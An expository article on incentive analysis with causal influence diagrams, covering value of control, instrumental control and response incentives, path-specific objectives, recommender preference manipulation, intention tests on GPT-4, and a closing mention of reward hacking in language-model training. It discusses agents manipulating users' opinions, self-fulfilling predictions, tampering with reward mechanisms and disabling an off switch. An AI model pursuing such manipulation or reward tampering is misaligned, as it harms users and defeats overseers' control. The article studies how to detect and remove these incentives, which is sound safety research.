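# Control and impact incentives in causal influence diagrams

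## Causal influence diagrams and the first incentive criteria, to 2019

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's decisions, the quantities the agent tries to maximise, and whatever else matters in the situation. Arrows show what causes what. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to study incentives, meaning which things an agent would benefit from observing or changing. Much of the theory comes from a group around Tom Everitt at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Ryan Carey at the University of Oxford, who began publishing it in 2019.

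This work examines how much can be predicted about an agent's behaviour from its goal and environment, without looking inside the agent. In ordinary cases, quite a lot can be. A chess player often has reason to capture the opponent's queen, and a pilot has reason to move to a safe altitude, whether the player or pilot is a person or a program. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) gave these examples in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* and stated the assumption that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goal. The environment matters as much as the goal, since a safe altitude for a helicopter is not a safe altitude for an aeroplane. Such predictions therefore need a precise model of the environment, and in particular of the causal relationships within it.

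Decision analysts devised influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead use them to predict what a system will do, assuming that training has made it good at its objective.

### The recommender example

A system might choose which posts to show a user with the objective of getting clicks. Its designers would be happy for it to match posts to the user's interests, but not to use polarising posts to change the user's opinions so that clicks became easier to get.

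The diagram for this problem has three types of node. The choice of posts is a decision node. Clicks are a utility node, which the agent maximises. The user's opinions are structure nodes, as is anything that is neither a decision nor a utility. Arrows run from posts to opinions, from opinions to clicks, and directly from posts to clicks, because some posts are more tempting than others. Arrows into a decision node are different because they show what the agent observes before it chooses. The arrows never form a loop. In the fuller version that Everitt and Carey's group drew in 2021, the recommender observes a model of the user's original opinions, which also shape the later ones.

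A structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), adds numbers to the diagram. It gives every node except the decision a function that sets the node's value from the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and a source of chance that stands for everything the modeller left out. It also gives a probability distribution over those sources of chance. The agent supplies the decision's function, called the policy, which picks a decision from what the agent observes. An optimal policy maximises expected total utility. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed a model of this kind in 2002, and Carey's *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024) sets it out in full.

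Here is a small SCIM for the recommender, with invented numbers. The decision D is 0 if the system shows inert posts and 1 if it shows political ones. The user's opinion simply follows the posts, so O = D. Clicks are

U = 2 + D + 3O.

The user clicks twice whatever happens, once more if the posts are political, and three more times if political posts have changed the user's opinion. Nothing in the model is random, and the system observes nothing. Inert posts get 2 clicks and political posts get 6, so the optimal policy is to show political posts.

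Finding out how many of those clicks come from the changed opinion requires intervening on the model. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, cuts it off from its usual causes, and traces the effects on other variables. Carey uses a lawn and a sprinkler that is on half the time to show how this differs from observing a variable. In his example, someone who sees healthy grass should put the chance that the sprinkler is on at 90%, but someone who lays healthy turf should leave it at 50%, because the state of the grass does not affect the sprinkler.

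A nested counterfactual chains two such steps together. First work out what the opinion would have been under a different decision. With D = 0, it would have been 0. Then go back to the world where the system shows political posts, and set the opinion to that value while changing nothing else:

U = 2 + 1 + 3 × 0 = 3.

Clicks are 3 instead of 6. The usual notation is U with the subscript O_d, where d is the alternative decision, here 0. Political posts earn four more clicks than inert ones. Three of those clicks come through the change in the user's opinion, and one comes from the posts' own appeal.

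The split depends on having the right arrows. Suppose a modeller left out the arrow from opinions to clicks and wrote U = 2 + 4D. This model also gives 2 clicks for inert posts and 6 for political ones, with the same opinions in each case, so logs of the recommender's ordinary behaviour would fit both models equally well. But its nested counterfactual is 6, because opinions no longer affect clicks. Carey uses a similar pair of diagrams to argue that every arrow has to reflect a real cause. Older work on influence diagrams required only that whatever a decision affects should lie downstream of it, and the faulty model meets this requirement.

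### What the arrows alone can settle

A designer may know roughly which variables affect which, but not the numerical relationships between them. A graphical criterion is a test for an incentive that uses only the arrows in the diagram.

Such a test should be sound and complete. A criterion is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no model with that diagram has the incentive, whatever the model's functions and probabilities. It is complete if, whenever it does not rule out an incentive, at least one model with that diagram has it. Other models with the same diagram may not, so finding out whether a particular model has the incentive requires knowing its functions and probabilities.

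Most of these criteria build on d-separation, a way to read off a graph whether learning one variable could tell you anything about another, given what you already know. Information can flow along the arrows in either direction. If A causes B and B causes C, or if B is a common cause of A and C, knowing B closes the path through B between A and C. A path through a common effect is instead closed until you learn the effect or something further downstream. For example, a burglar and an earthquake can each set off a house alarm. Normally, learning about one tells you nothing about the other, but once you know the alarm has rung, or the security company has called about it, a report of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is closed, and they are then statistically independent in every model with that graph. If some path is open,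 they are dependent in at least one such model.

This yields a test for observations an agent can ignore. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a fitness app that recommends a calorie intake. The best intake depends on how physically active the user is, which the app cannot measure. It has only a step count and an estimate of walking distance that another program computes from the step count. The step count is informative because physical activity affects both it and the user's fitness. The distance estimate adds no information, because every path from it to fitness is closed given the step count and the app's own decision.

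Deleting the arrow from the distance estimate to the decision does not reduce the app's best achievable performance, because some optimal policy ignores the estimate. Deleting all such arrows gives the minimal reduction, called the reduced graph in the 2019 paper. The recommender's diagram has no such arrows, so its minimal reduction is the original diagram.

### Value of control

In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues study which variables an agent would gain by observing, and which it would gain by controlling, in any diagram with a single decision. They call the first kind of gain an observation incentive. It is equivalent to a positive value of information, a concept the decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced in 1966, and the test for it is again d-separation. Earlier authors had proved that the test was sound, and Everitt and colleagues proved that it was also complete. Completeness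 is harder to prove than it looks, because an open path guarantees only that some model makes utility depend on the variable. To create an incentive, that dependence must also change the highest expected utility the agent can reach.

Of the two incentives, the "intervention incentive" is the one that matters for manipulation. It exists for a variable X when the value of control is positive, meaning that the agent's best achievable expected utility would rise if it could choose a new rule for setting X along with its policy. Decision analysts had described the value of control as what a decision-maker should be willing to pay "a hypothetical wizard" to set the variable for them.

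A coin game from Carey shows the arithmetic. A player guesses how a fair coin has landed, without seeing it, and earns 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Any guess is right half the time, so the best expected utility is 0.5. Now give the player control of the coin. They set it to heads, guess heads, and earn 1 every time. Control of the coin is worth 0.5. (So is a look at it before guessing, which makes the value of information 0.5 too.)

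Under Everitt and colleagues' criterion, a diagram allows an intervention incentive on a variable if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from that variable to a utility node. The only earlier rule, published by Ross Shachter in 1986, applied the same test to the original diagram. That rule is sound but not complete. In the original diagram of the fitness app, the distance estimate has a path to fitness through the calorie recommendation, so Shachter's rule does not exclude an incentive on the estimate. The minimal reduction removes that path, so the newer criterion does exclude one.

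The tracker's firmware, by contrast, keeps its path to the utility node. Better firmware would make the step count more accurate and the recommendation better informed. The criterion covers both this kind of control, which is valuable for the information it brings, and control of the user's physical activity, which would improve fitness directly.

Soundness is easier to prove than completeness. If no directed path leads from X to utility, setting X cannot change utility. If the only paths run through observations that an optimal policy can ignore, setting X cannot raise the best expected utility. For completeness, the proof constructs a model for each diagram with any other kind of path, in which controlling X raises expected utility. Where the path avoids the decision, X is 0 or 1 with equal probability and every node along the path copies it, so expected utility is 0.5 without control and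 1 when X is set to 1. Where the path goes through the decision, X switches an observation on. In the simplest case, a hidden variable S is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the agent observes X times S, and its utility is its decision (+1 or −1) times S. X is normally 0, so the observation is always 0 and the agent's expected utility is 0. If X is set to 1, the observation reveals S and the agent can achieve a utility of 1.

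The three-node recommender shows that a diagram can allow an incentive that is absent under particular numbers. Opinion has a directed path to clicks, so the diagram allows an intervention incentive on opinion. With the numbers given above, however, the value of control is zero, because political posts already produce the opinion that earns the most clicks, and controlling opinion directly could not raise the expected total above 6. If political posts swayed the user only half the time, their expected clicks would fall to 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.5. Control of opinion would restore the 6, so it would be worth 1.5. This makes the value of control an odd measure of incentives to manipulate, since it is zero exactly when the system already has complete control over the user's opinion.

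### Incentive without ability

The opposite mismatch led to further development of the theory. In the coin game, controlling the coin would be worth 0.5, but the guess cannot affect the coin.

Everitt and colleagues found the same gap in their main safety example, a question-answering system that is rewarded when its answer proves correct. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may panic and the company may fail because of the prediction. The diagram has a directed path from the state of the world to the reward, so the system may gain by making self-fulfilling prophecies. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had proposed a remedy called a counterfactual oracle. The operators toss a biased coin for each question. On heads they read the answer and set the reward to 0 regardless. On tails nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it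 with what happened and sets the reward accordingly. In the diagram for heads, no path leads from the world to the reward, so the system has no incentive to influence the world. In the diagram for tails, the system has that incentive, but no arrow leads from the answer to the world, so it lacks the ability to act on it.

That explains Armstrong's scheme well, but the intervention incentive supplies only half of the explanation. On tails, the path from world to reward remains, so the criterion gives the same result as for the ordinary, dangerous system. The reader has to notice the missing arrow separately.

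The wider notion is arguably worth keeping because models are only approximations. An agent may be able to affect X even if the model shows no way for its decision to do so. The paper points out that the right sequence of moves can make a Super Mario game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to rewrite its own reward. If a variable would be valuable to control, omitting a single arrow from the model could be a serious mistake. The 2019 criterion identifies such variables, so it works well as a list of what to guard.

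The criterion is too broad to predict behaviour, as Everitt and colleagues partly conceded when they explained their terminology. They avoided the term "control incentive" because, in their view, an incentive to control should apply only to variables the agent can influence. In the recommender example, controlling the user's original opinions would be valuable because they shape the later opinions and, through them, the clicks. But the system cannot influence the original opinions, since the user formed them before it chose any posts.

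Carey and colleagues objected to the 2019 definition using the example of a chess program. The program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, so by that definition it always has an intervention incentive on the resignation, even when it cannot cause it. Their replacement, now called the instrumental control incentive, also requires that the agent's decision can affect the variable.

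## The instrumental control incentive and its path criterion, 2020 to 2021

The value of control depends on a power the agent may not have. In January 2020, Carey and colleagues set out to describe the incentives that shape the decision an agent can actually make. Their running example is a lecturer who wants the students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online.

The lecturer would benefit from controlling either student illness or attendance, but controls only the decision D. X_d is the value X would take if the decision were d. Illness is the same whatever the lecturer decides, so for illness X_d equals X. Attendance may fall if the lecture goes online, so for attendance X_d may differ from X. U(X_d) applies the nested counterfactual from the recommender example to the test results. If U(X_d) differs from U for some d, the lecturer's influence on X affects the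 results.

### The 2020 definition

The 2020 paper calls the new concept a control incentive. X has one if, for every optimal policy π*, there are an observed context pa and an alternative decision d such that

E[U(X_d) | pa] ≠ E[U | pa].

U is total utility, E is the expected value under π*, and pa is the context, a set of values for what the agent observes before it decides. The context must have a probability above zero, so a situation that never arises cannot create an incentive.

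The three-node recommender observes nothing, so it has only one context, and its only optimal policy is to show political posts. These posts get 6 clicks, but would get 3 if the user held the opinion that inert posts would have left. The user's opinion therefore has a control incentive, although its value of control was zero with the same numbers. In the coin game, U(X_d) equals U for every guess, so the coin has no control incentive, although its value of control is positive.

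A single context is enough to create a control incentive, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the lecturer knows whether a class consists of undergraduates or graduate students. Graduate students always attend, while undergraduates stay at home if the lecture is online. The average test score is 60, plus 10 if the lecture is online and 20 if the students attend. For undergraduates, the best choice is an offline lecture, which gives 80. If the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what an online lecture would produce, the score would be 60. For graduate students, the best choice is an online lecture, which gives 90. They would also attend an offline lecture, so substituting that attendance leaves the score at 90. Attendance therefore has a control incentive because of the undergraduate classes alone.

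The definition is stricter because the inequality must hold for every optimal policy. Suppose the recommender has a third option, posts with catchy headlines, which get 6 clicks from any user regardless of opinion. Political posts also get 6, but 3 of those still depend on changing the user's opinion. One optimal policy now makes no use of the opinion, so the control incentive disappears. A system trained only to get clicks might still settle on the political posts. The absence of a control incentive therefore means that the agent can act optimally without influencing X, but it may influence X anyway.

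The inequality can also hold when the change the agent causes lowers its utility. Suppose that changed opinions reduce the recommender's clicks by one, so that U = 2 + 3D − O, still with O = D. Political posts get 4 clicks and inert posts get 2, so the system shows political posts. If it could show them without changing opinions, it would get 5. Since 5 differs from 4, opinion has a control incentive, even though changing opinions reduces clicks. A control incentive is therefore not always a motive for the change that the agent brings about.

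In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give a reading that fits this case. They imagine an agent with two copies of its decision. One copy affects the environment only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. X has an instrumental control incentive if how the first copy is set affects utility. In the original recommender, the agent would set both copies to political posts. In the version where a changed opinion means one fewer click, it would set the copy that acts through opinion to inert posts.

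### A natural indirect effect

Carey and colleagues note that the difference between U(X_d) and U is a natural indirect effect. The concept comes from the study of causal mediation, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. James Robins and Sander Greenland worked on it in 1992, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked on it in 2001. The effect is indirect because it reaches utility only through X. It is natural because X takes whatever value it would have had under d in each case, instead of one fixed value in all cases. For the recommender's opinion variable, the natural indirect effect of switching from political to inert posts is 3 − 6 = −3 clicks.

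This number is the opinion's share of the total in the three-node model, but not in every model. Suppose that clicks were U = 2 + 4 × D × O, so that political posts attract extra clicks only from users whose opinions have changed. Political posts still get 6 clicks and inert posts 2. Starting from political posts, resetting the opinion loses all 4 extra clicks, and so does resetting the posts while keeping the changed opinion. These losses add up to 8, twice the actual difference. Starting from inert posts, changing the opinion alone gains nothing. The definition avoids some of this ambiguity by always starting from an optimal policy, but the size of the effect still needs careful interpretation.

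### The new name and the missing quantifier

Everitt and colleagues published the theory in the AAAI conference proceedings in May 2021 and renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive". The incentive is called instrumental because controlling X is a means of obtaining utility, so effects on X that make no difference to utility do not count. The name also links the concept to "instrumental goals", such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, which AI safety researchers had argued would be useful for many different final goals.

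The 2021 version also rewords the definition, fixing the context first and then requiring the inequality to hold for all optimal policies. It does not specify whether the inequality must hold for some d or for every d, and neither does Carey's 2024 thesis.

With a single decision, fixing the context first does not change whether there is an incentive. The best decision in one context does not depend on what the policy does in another, so parts of different optimal policies can be combined into a new optimal policy. If, for every context, some optimal policy made no use of X there, combining those parts would give an optimal policy that made no use of X in any context. There would then be no incentive under the 2020 definition either.

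The treatment of d matters more, because if the inequality had to hold for every d, no variable could ever have the incentive. At least one optimal policy never randomises, and when d is the decision that policy makes, X_d = X and the inequality fails.

Requiring one d to work for all optimal policies also gives odd results. Suppose an app asks its questions in English or French, the answer form automatically uses the same language, and utility is 1 if the two languages match. Both choices are optimal, and both rely on the form changing to match. But any given d makes a difference only for the policy that chooses the other language. The 2020 wording, which lets each optimal policy have its own d, gives the sensible answer that the form's language has the incentive. The later proofs are consistent with this reading, since they use only one alternative decision.

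### The path criterion and its proof

The renaming left the graphical criterion unchanged. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

Unlike the test for value of control, the path criterion for an instrumental control incentive does not need a minimal reduction. The graph has no loops, so a path that starts at the decision cannot include an arrow into the decision. The result is therefore the same whether or not the agent's observations are worth having.

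In the lecturer's diagram, attendance and test results meet the path criterion. Student illness and the number of graduate students do not, because no path leads to them from the decision. In the fuller recommender diagram, only the influenced opinions and the clicks meet the criterion. The original opinions and the system's model of them do not, although both can have a positive value of control. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a recommender might exploit the influenced opinions by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. This could raise the click rate, because a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

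To prove soundness, suppose that no directed path runs from D through X to a utility node. Then either no directed path runs from D to X or none runs from X to a utility node, since two such paths would join at X to form a path from D to a utility node.

If there is no path from D to X, then X_d = X when the sources of chance are held fixed. This can be shown by going through the variables in the order of the arrows. A variable that is not downstream of D has no parents downstream of D, so changing D does not change its parents or the variable itself. Setting X to X_d therefore gives X the value it already had, and U(X_d) = U.

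In the other case, no path leads from X to a utility node. By the same step-by-step argument, setting X to any value does not change utility, so again U(X_d) = U. Expected utilities are then equal in every context, so there is no incentive.

This argument applies to every policy, optimal or not, so a missing path establishes more than the definition requires. In the catchy headlines example, the incentive on opinion disappeared because one optimal policy did not rely on influencing opinion, although another still benefited from doing so. When the path is missing, no policy gains or loses utility through X, however well or badly it was trained.

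For completeness, suppose that the diagram does contain a path from D through X to a utility node U. The proof builds a model in which X has the incentive:

- Every variable on the path takes the value 0 or 1, and each one after D copies the variable before it.
- Every other variable that needs a function is always 0. Any remaining arrows stay in the diagram, but the functions ignore them.
- Utility then equals the decision, U = D, so the optimal policy chooses D = 1 and obtains 1.
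- With d = 0, X would have been 0. Setting X to 0 makes everything after it on the path 0, including U. So U(X_d) = 0 while U = 1.

In the three-node recommender, this construction gives O = D and U = O, so the user clicks only after political posts have changed their opinion.

Carey later extended the definition and the criterion to sets of variables. A diagram admits the incentive on a set if at least one member lies on a path from the decision to utility. Computing the incentive for one variable at a time can miss an incentive on a set, because changing any one of several variables may be enough to raise utility. Suppose political posts change the opinions of both a user and the user's friends, and either change is enough to win the extra clicks. Resetting only one opinion doesn't reduce the clicks, so neither has the incentive alone. The pair has it because resetting both loses the extra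 clicks.

### What follows from a path or its absence

A designer can rule out the incentive without measuring anything if the diagram lacks the path. But the presence of a path shows only that some model with that diagram has the incentive. That might be only the artificial model from the proof, which may bear little resemblance to the system in question.

No one has proved how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows one. Carey suggests that a proof might follow the pattern of a 1995 result about d-separation, which showed that an open path makes two variables dependent in almost all models. A similar result for incentives would make the presence of a path much more informative, but it would not show how large the incentive is.

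Designers often care about the size of an incentive, which the diagram does not show. The diagram is the same whether clicks equal 2 + D + 3O or 2 + D + 0.001O, although half of the 6 clicks depend on the changed opinion in the first case and almost none do in the second. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help to compare the strengths of different incentives. A company choosing between two recommenders that both have a path through users' opinions would have to estimate the coefficients.

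Correctly ruling out a control incentive on a variable may be of little practical use if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Carey and colleagues warn that a control incentive on one variable can produce the same kinds of decisions as one on another variable. Suppose that clicks depend on the user's mood and not on their opinions, but the posts with the strongest effect on mood also make opinions more extreme. The criterion would correctly rule out a control incentive on opinions, but the system would still polarise the user.

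The negative result also depends on the diagram including every causal arrow. Without an arrow from opinions to clicks, the earlier recommender model has no path through opinions, so the criterion would rule out an incentive that exists. Everitt and colleagues make the same point with a pair of diagrams that give identical results under every policy.

To expose the error, someone would have to show political posts while keeping the user's opinion unchanged, and see whether clicks fell to 3. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers often know the arrows because they chose the agent's objective and set-up themselves. That seems a fair defence for arrows into a reward function, but it is weaker for arrows into or out of a user's opinions.

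### Response incentives

The 2020 paper also replaced the observation incentive with the response incentive. A pilot whose altimeter is broken beyond repair would still gain from seeing the plane's altitude, but that gain cannot affect the pilot's decisions. A variable X has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on X would change the decision in at least one setting of the sources of chance. The criterion is a directed path from X to the decision in the minimal reduction, so the agent need not observe X itself.

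Everitt and colleagues apply this to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their example, race affects which school a student attends, school affects grades, and gender affects neither. The diagram admits a response incentive on race but not on gender. Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that changing a sensitive attribute would not change the decision. Every optimal policy violates this requirement exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. Hiding the high school from the predictor removes the incentive on race.

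A response incentive is desirable for shutdown instructions, because without one some optimal policy ignores the instruction. But a response incentive guarantees only that the instruction can change the decision, so an agent that reacted by disabling its off switch would also satisfy the definition. Everitt and colleagues leave the question of when an agent responds appropriately to further work.

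## Removing control incentives, and tests on real systems, from 2020

A designer who finds an unwanted path through a user's opinions could cut it either before or after the opinions. Carey and colleagues argued in 2020 that designers can do little to stop posts from influencing people, but do choose the objective. They proposed changing the objective so that the path no longer reaches utility.

### The redesigned recommender

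In their version, the system no longer earns a reward for real clicks. It earns the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions. In the running example, clicks are U = 2 + D + 3O and the original opinion is 0, so the objective becomes

2 + D + 3 × 0 = 2 + D.

Later changes in opinion make no difference to this reward, and the instrumental control incentive on opinion vanishes.

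The prediction model can bring the problem back. Engineers might fit it to logs of the recommender's ordinary behaviour, in which every user who saw political posts also changed their opinion. The model would then predict 6 clicks for political posts and 2 for inert ones, making the reward 2 + 4D. No path would run through the user's actual opinion, but the system would still be fully rewarded for clicks that only a changed opinion produces, because the type of post would act as a proxy for the opinion. To avoid this, Carey and colleagues suggest training the predictor on users who have each seen only one post, or using a predictor that treats posts as independent of one another.

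Carey's 2024 thesis has a different objective, which he calls hypothetical clicks. It rewards the system for the clicks its chosen posts would get if the user's opinions were what they would have been after inert posts. In the running example, inert posts leave the opinion at 0, so the objective is again 2 + D. The system still has an incentive to influence the hypothetical clicks, so it has reason to pick posts that people like.

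The two proposals give different rewards when opinions change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. In the earlier variant, U = 2 + 4 × D × O, political posts attract extra clicks only from users with changed opinions. If a user's friends have already changed the user's mind, a reward based on the original opinion is 2 for either kind of post. Carey's version uses the opinion the user would have after inert posts, which here is 1, so the reward for political posts is 6 and the system has a reason to serve the user's new interest.

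Removing the incentive does not always change what the system does. Under the objective 2 + D, political posts score 3 and inert posts score 2, so the system still shows political posts. The user's opinion still changes, and real clicks are still 6. The redesign changes the choice only when political posts get more clicks than inert posts solely because they change the user's opinion. If real clicks were U = 2 − D + 3O, political posts would get 4 clicks and inert posts 2, but the redesigned objective would be 2 − D, which is higher for inert posts. The system would then show inert posts, and the company would lose half its clicks.

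### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned this repair into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The method applies to parts of the environment they call delicate, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Political views are one example, because there may be no acceptable way to rank them in a reward function. Another is the mechanism that computes the reward, because an agent that alters it may escape any penalty for doing so.

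The designer first picks a default action, such as showing inert posts, and works out what value the delicate variable Z would take after it. The designer then scores each candidate action by the utility it would produce if Z had that default value and everything else responded as usual. Subtracting the utility of the default action gives what Judea Pearl called a path-specific effect, here the action's effect along every path that avoids Z. In the recommender example, this effect is (2 + D) − 2 = D. The subtraction doesn't change which action scores highest.

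With several time steps, the method fixes a policy for the agent's future actions and scores one action at a time. It then deletes the arrows into Z from the action and from any other variable through which the action could reach Z. This leaves no directed path from the action to Z, so the path criterion rules out the incentive. Training makes the agent optimal for a world where it cannot affect Z, so it has the incentives of that world even though it can still affect Z when it acts.

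The default value of Z can come from simulating a trusted policy, from a rule for how Z normally evolves, or from Z's current value. It must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the path returns.

In one small example, a robot must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person and gets 10. The path-specific agent evaluates each action as if the person will stay where they are, so it sees no gain in pushing and takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short way.

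A penalty for pushing would work just as well here. The method is meant for cases where nobody can write the penalty down.

Several earlier proposals are versions of the same idea. Everitt and colleagues had suggested preventing preference manipulation by rewarding a recommender according to a frozen model of the user's preferences, which amounts to holding Z at a fixed value. Work on reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward, had suggested judging future outcomes by the current reward function, or by the one that would exist under another policy. David Krueger and colleagues had studied systems that shift their own future data, for instance by changing which users they will meet, and had proposed moving the systems between environments so that they would not benefit from the shift. Jessica Taylor had described the one-step version in 2016.

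### Drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on a recommender simulation that Krueger's group had built. The simulation had 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A user's preferences determined the chance of a click, and each click made that type of user visit more often. Users also came to like whatever they were shown. A population of small neural networks chose the articles, and every 10 steps, copies of the most successful networks replaced the least successful. This selection favoured networks that made their users' tastes more predictable.

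The experiment treated preferences as delicate but let the networks earn users' loyalty through good service. It changed only the score used to select which networks survived. One variant calculated the score from users' starting preferences, another from the preferences they would have had under a random recommender, and a third using a simple rule for how preferences change. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and the team averaged the results over 100 runs.

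All three variants slowed the drift in preferences, and the random-recommender baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger's remedy of moving networks between environments reduced drift at first because it slowed learning. Later it produced more drift than no remedy because it made the networks more accurate.

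But the drift did not stop. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing people the topics they already liked. A recommender can do this without any incentive to change preferences. The recommender with the objective 2 + D has the same problem, since it changes the user's opinion as a by-product of showing posts with more immediate appeal.

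The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions, but note that this could fail if the content that most interests someone also happens to radicalise them. An example can show that a variable is unstable, but proving stability seems hard. Earlier proposals relied on stability without acknowledging it. This seems to me the most serious objection to the approach, because nobody has measured the stability of the variables people most want to protect.

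### Clicks that nobody can observe

Hypothetical clicks are also hard to measure. Users' opinions change as they see political posts, so no log records how a user would have clicked on the same posts if their opinion had stayed the same. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can identify path-specific effects over a single step but not, in general, over several.

For example, in the simulation, an article may make a user more loyal, and loyalty affects both future clicks and future preferences. To score the article, the designer must combine the clicks of a user who became loyal with the preferences the same user would have developed without becoming loyal. An experiment can put each user in only one of these conditions, but the method worked in the simulation because a simulator can run both with the same random draws.

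Carey answers that designers can infer opinions from behaviour if they accept some assumptions. He cites *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), in which Carroll, Dragan and colleagues assumed a known rule for how users choose. Under this rule, users are more likely to pick items that better match their preferences. The researchers assumed no rule for how preferences change, but trained a neural network to estimate each user's next preferences from their past recommendations and choices. They used the choice rule to turn this estimate into a prediction of the user's next choice, then compared the prediction with the actual choice. The trained network could then simulate how users' preferences would change under a recommender that no one had deployed.

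Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. The network estimated preferences from 10,000 ten-step histories almost as well as a method that was given the exact way preferences changed. It still worked well when the assumed choice rule was somewhat wrong.

Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders to balance three scores: actual engagement, the value of the chosen items under the user's initial preferences, and their value under the preferences that a random recommender would have produced. A system trained by reinforcement learning for engagement alone scored 7.49, −0.08 and −1.09, respectively. When trained on all three, it scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which would matter to most companies.

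Those systems were trained on the true simulated users. When training used the learned model, adding the two extra scores still raised the true total from 3.36 to 15.52. The learned model ranked the systems correctly, but it overestimated the total for the engagement-only system at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, which made the worst system look much less harmful than it was.

This objective does not remove the control incentive, because actual engagement still depends on the user's changed preferences. The other two scores only counteract it. Carroll and colleagues doubted that removing incentives would be enough, since even short-sighted recommenders can shift users in unwanted ways. Their own short-sighted system did so, though less than the one that planned ahead. They did not test whether the estimates would hold for real people, whose beliefs and tastes change in more complicated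 ways.

### Intention

An incentive describes a decision problem, but questions of blame usually concern why a particular agent acted. Under the definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some alternative action would make the alternative at least as good as the action it chose. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire also destroys Alice's car, he intends to get the money, because he would not have lit the fire if the money had been certain anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because a guarantee that it would be destroyed would not have changed his mind.

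An instrumental control incentive depends on all the optimal policies in a model of the world, whereas intention depends on the policy the agent actually follows, the alternatives to it, and the agent's beliefs. For example, if a man on his way to kill his uncle runs over a pedestrian without knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle, he does not kill his uncle intentionally.

The earlier recommender, with clicks U = 2 + 3D − O, shows that the two concepts differ. Opinion has an instrumental control incentive there, although changing it loses the system a click. If inert posts were also guaranteed to change the opinion, they would get 2 − 1 = 1 click, still fewer than the 4 that political posts get. The changed opinion is therefore not a reason to show political posts, so the system does not intend it.

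For the original recommender, U = 2 + D + 3O, whether the change in opinion counts as intended depends on how finely the modeller draws the diagram. Guaranteeing the changed opinion raises inert posts from 2 clicks to 5, but political posts get 6, so the opinion alone does not explain the choice. Ward and colleagues allow an agent to intend several outcomes together if guaranteeing all of them would make the alternative as good and guaranteeing any smaller set of them would not. If the diagram has a separate node for the posts' immediate appeal, appeal and opinion form such a set, and the system intends both. The three-node diagram has no node for appeal, so the definition does not count the change in opinion as intended, even though the numbers are the same.

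Despite these differences, intention has the same criterion as an instrumental control incentive, which is a path from the decision through the variable to utility. If the decision cannot affect the variable, or the variable cannot affect utility, guaranteeing the variable's value gives no more reason to choose another action. The variable is then not in any smallest set of reasons for the decision. If there is such a path, then in the copying model from the earlier completeness proof, the variable is the whole reason for the decision.

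Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test of intent for when nobody can inspect an agent's beliefs. The tester guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. An agent that had always found the coin at the far right kept running there even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course, which under the test means it had intended to get the coin.

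The language model tests used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that getting the user to seek help had been a reason for its first answer. In another test, GPT-4 was told to make a user say "banana". It steered the conversation towards the word and stopped once the user said it, but kept trying when the user said "apple". When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

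Another case exposed a weakness in the test. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive. When the user named the explosive and added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about, or that the extra sentence changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Any sentence added to a prompt can do more than guarantee an outcome, so these few conversations illustrate the definition more than they measure GPT-4.

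### Applications in 2025

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (January 2025) brought the incentive analysis to the training of language models, using it to justify a defence against reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour that the designers would reject. They focused on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward.

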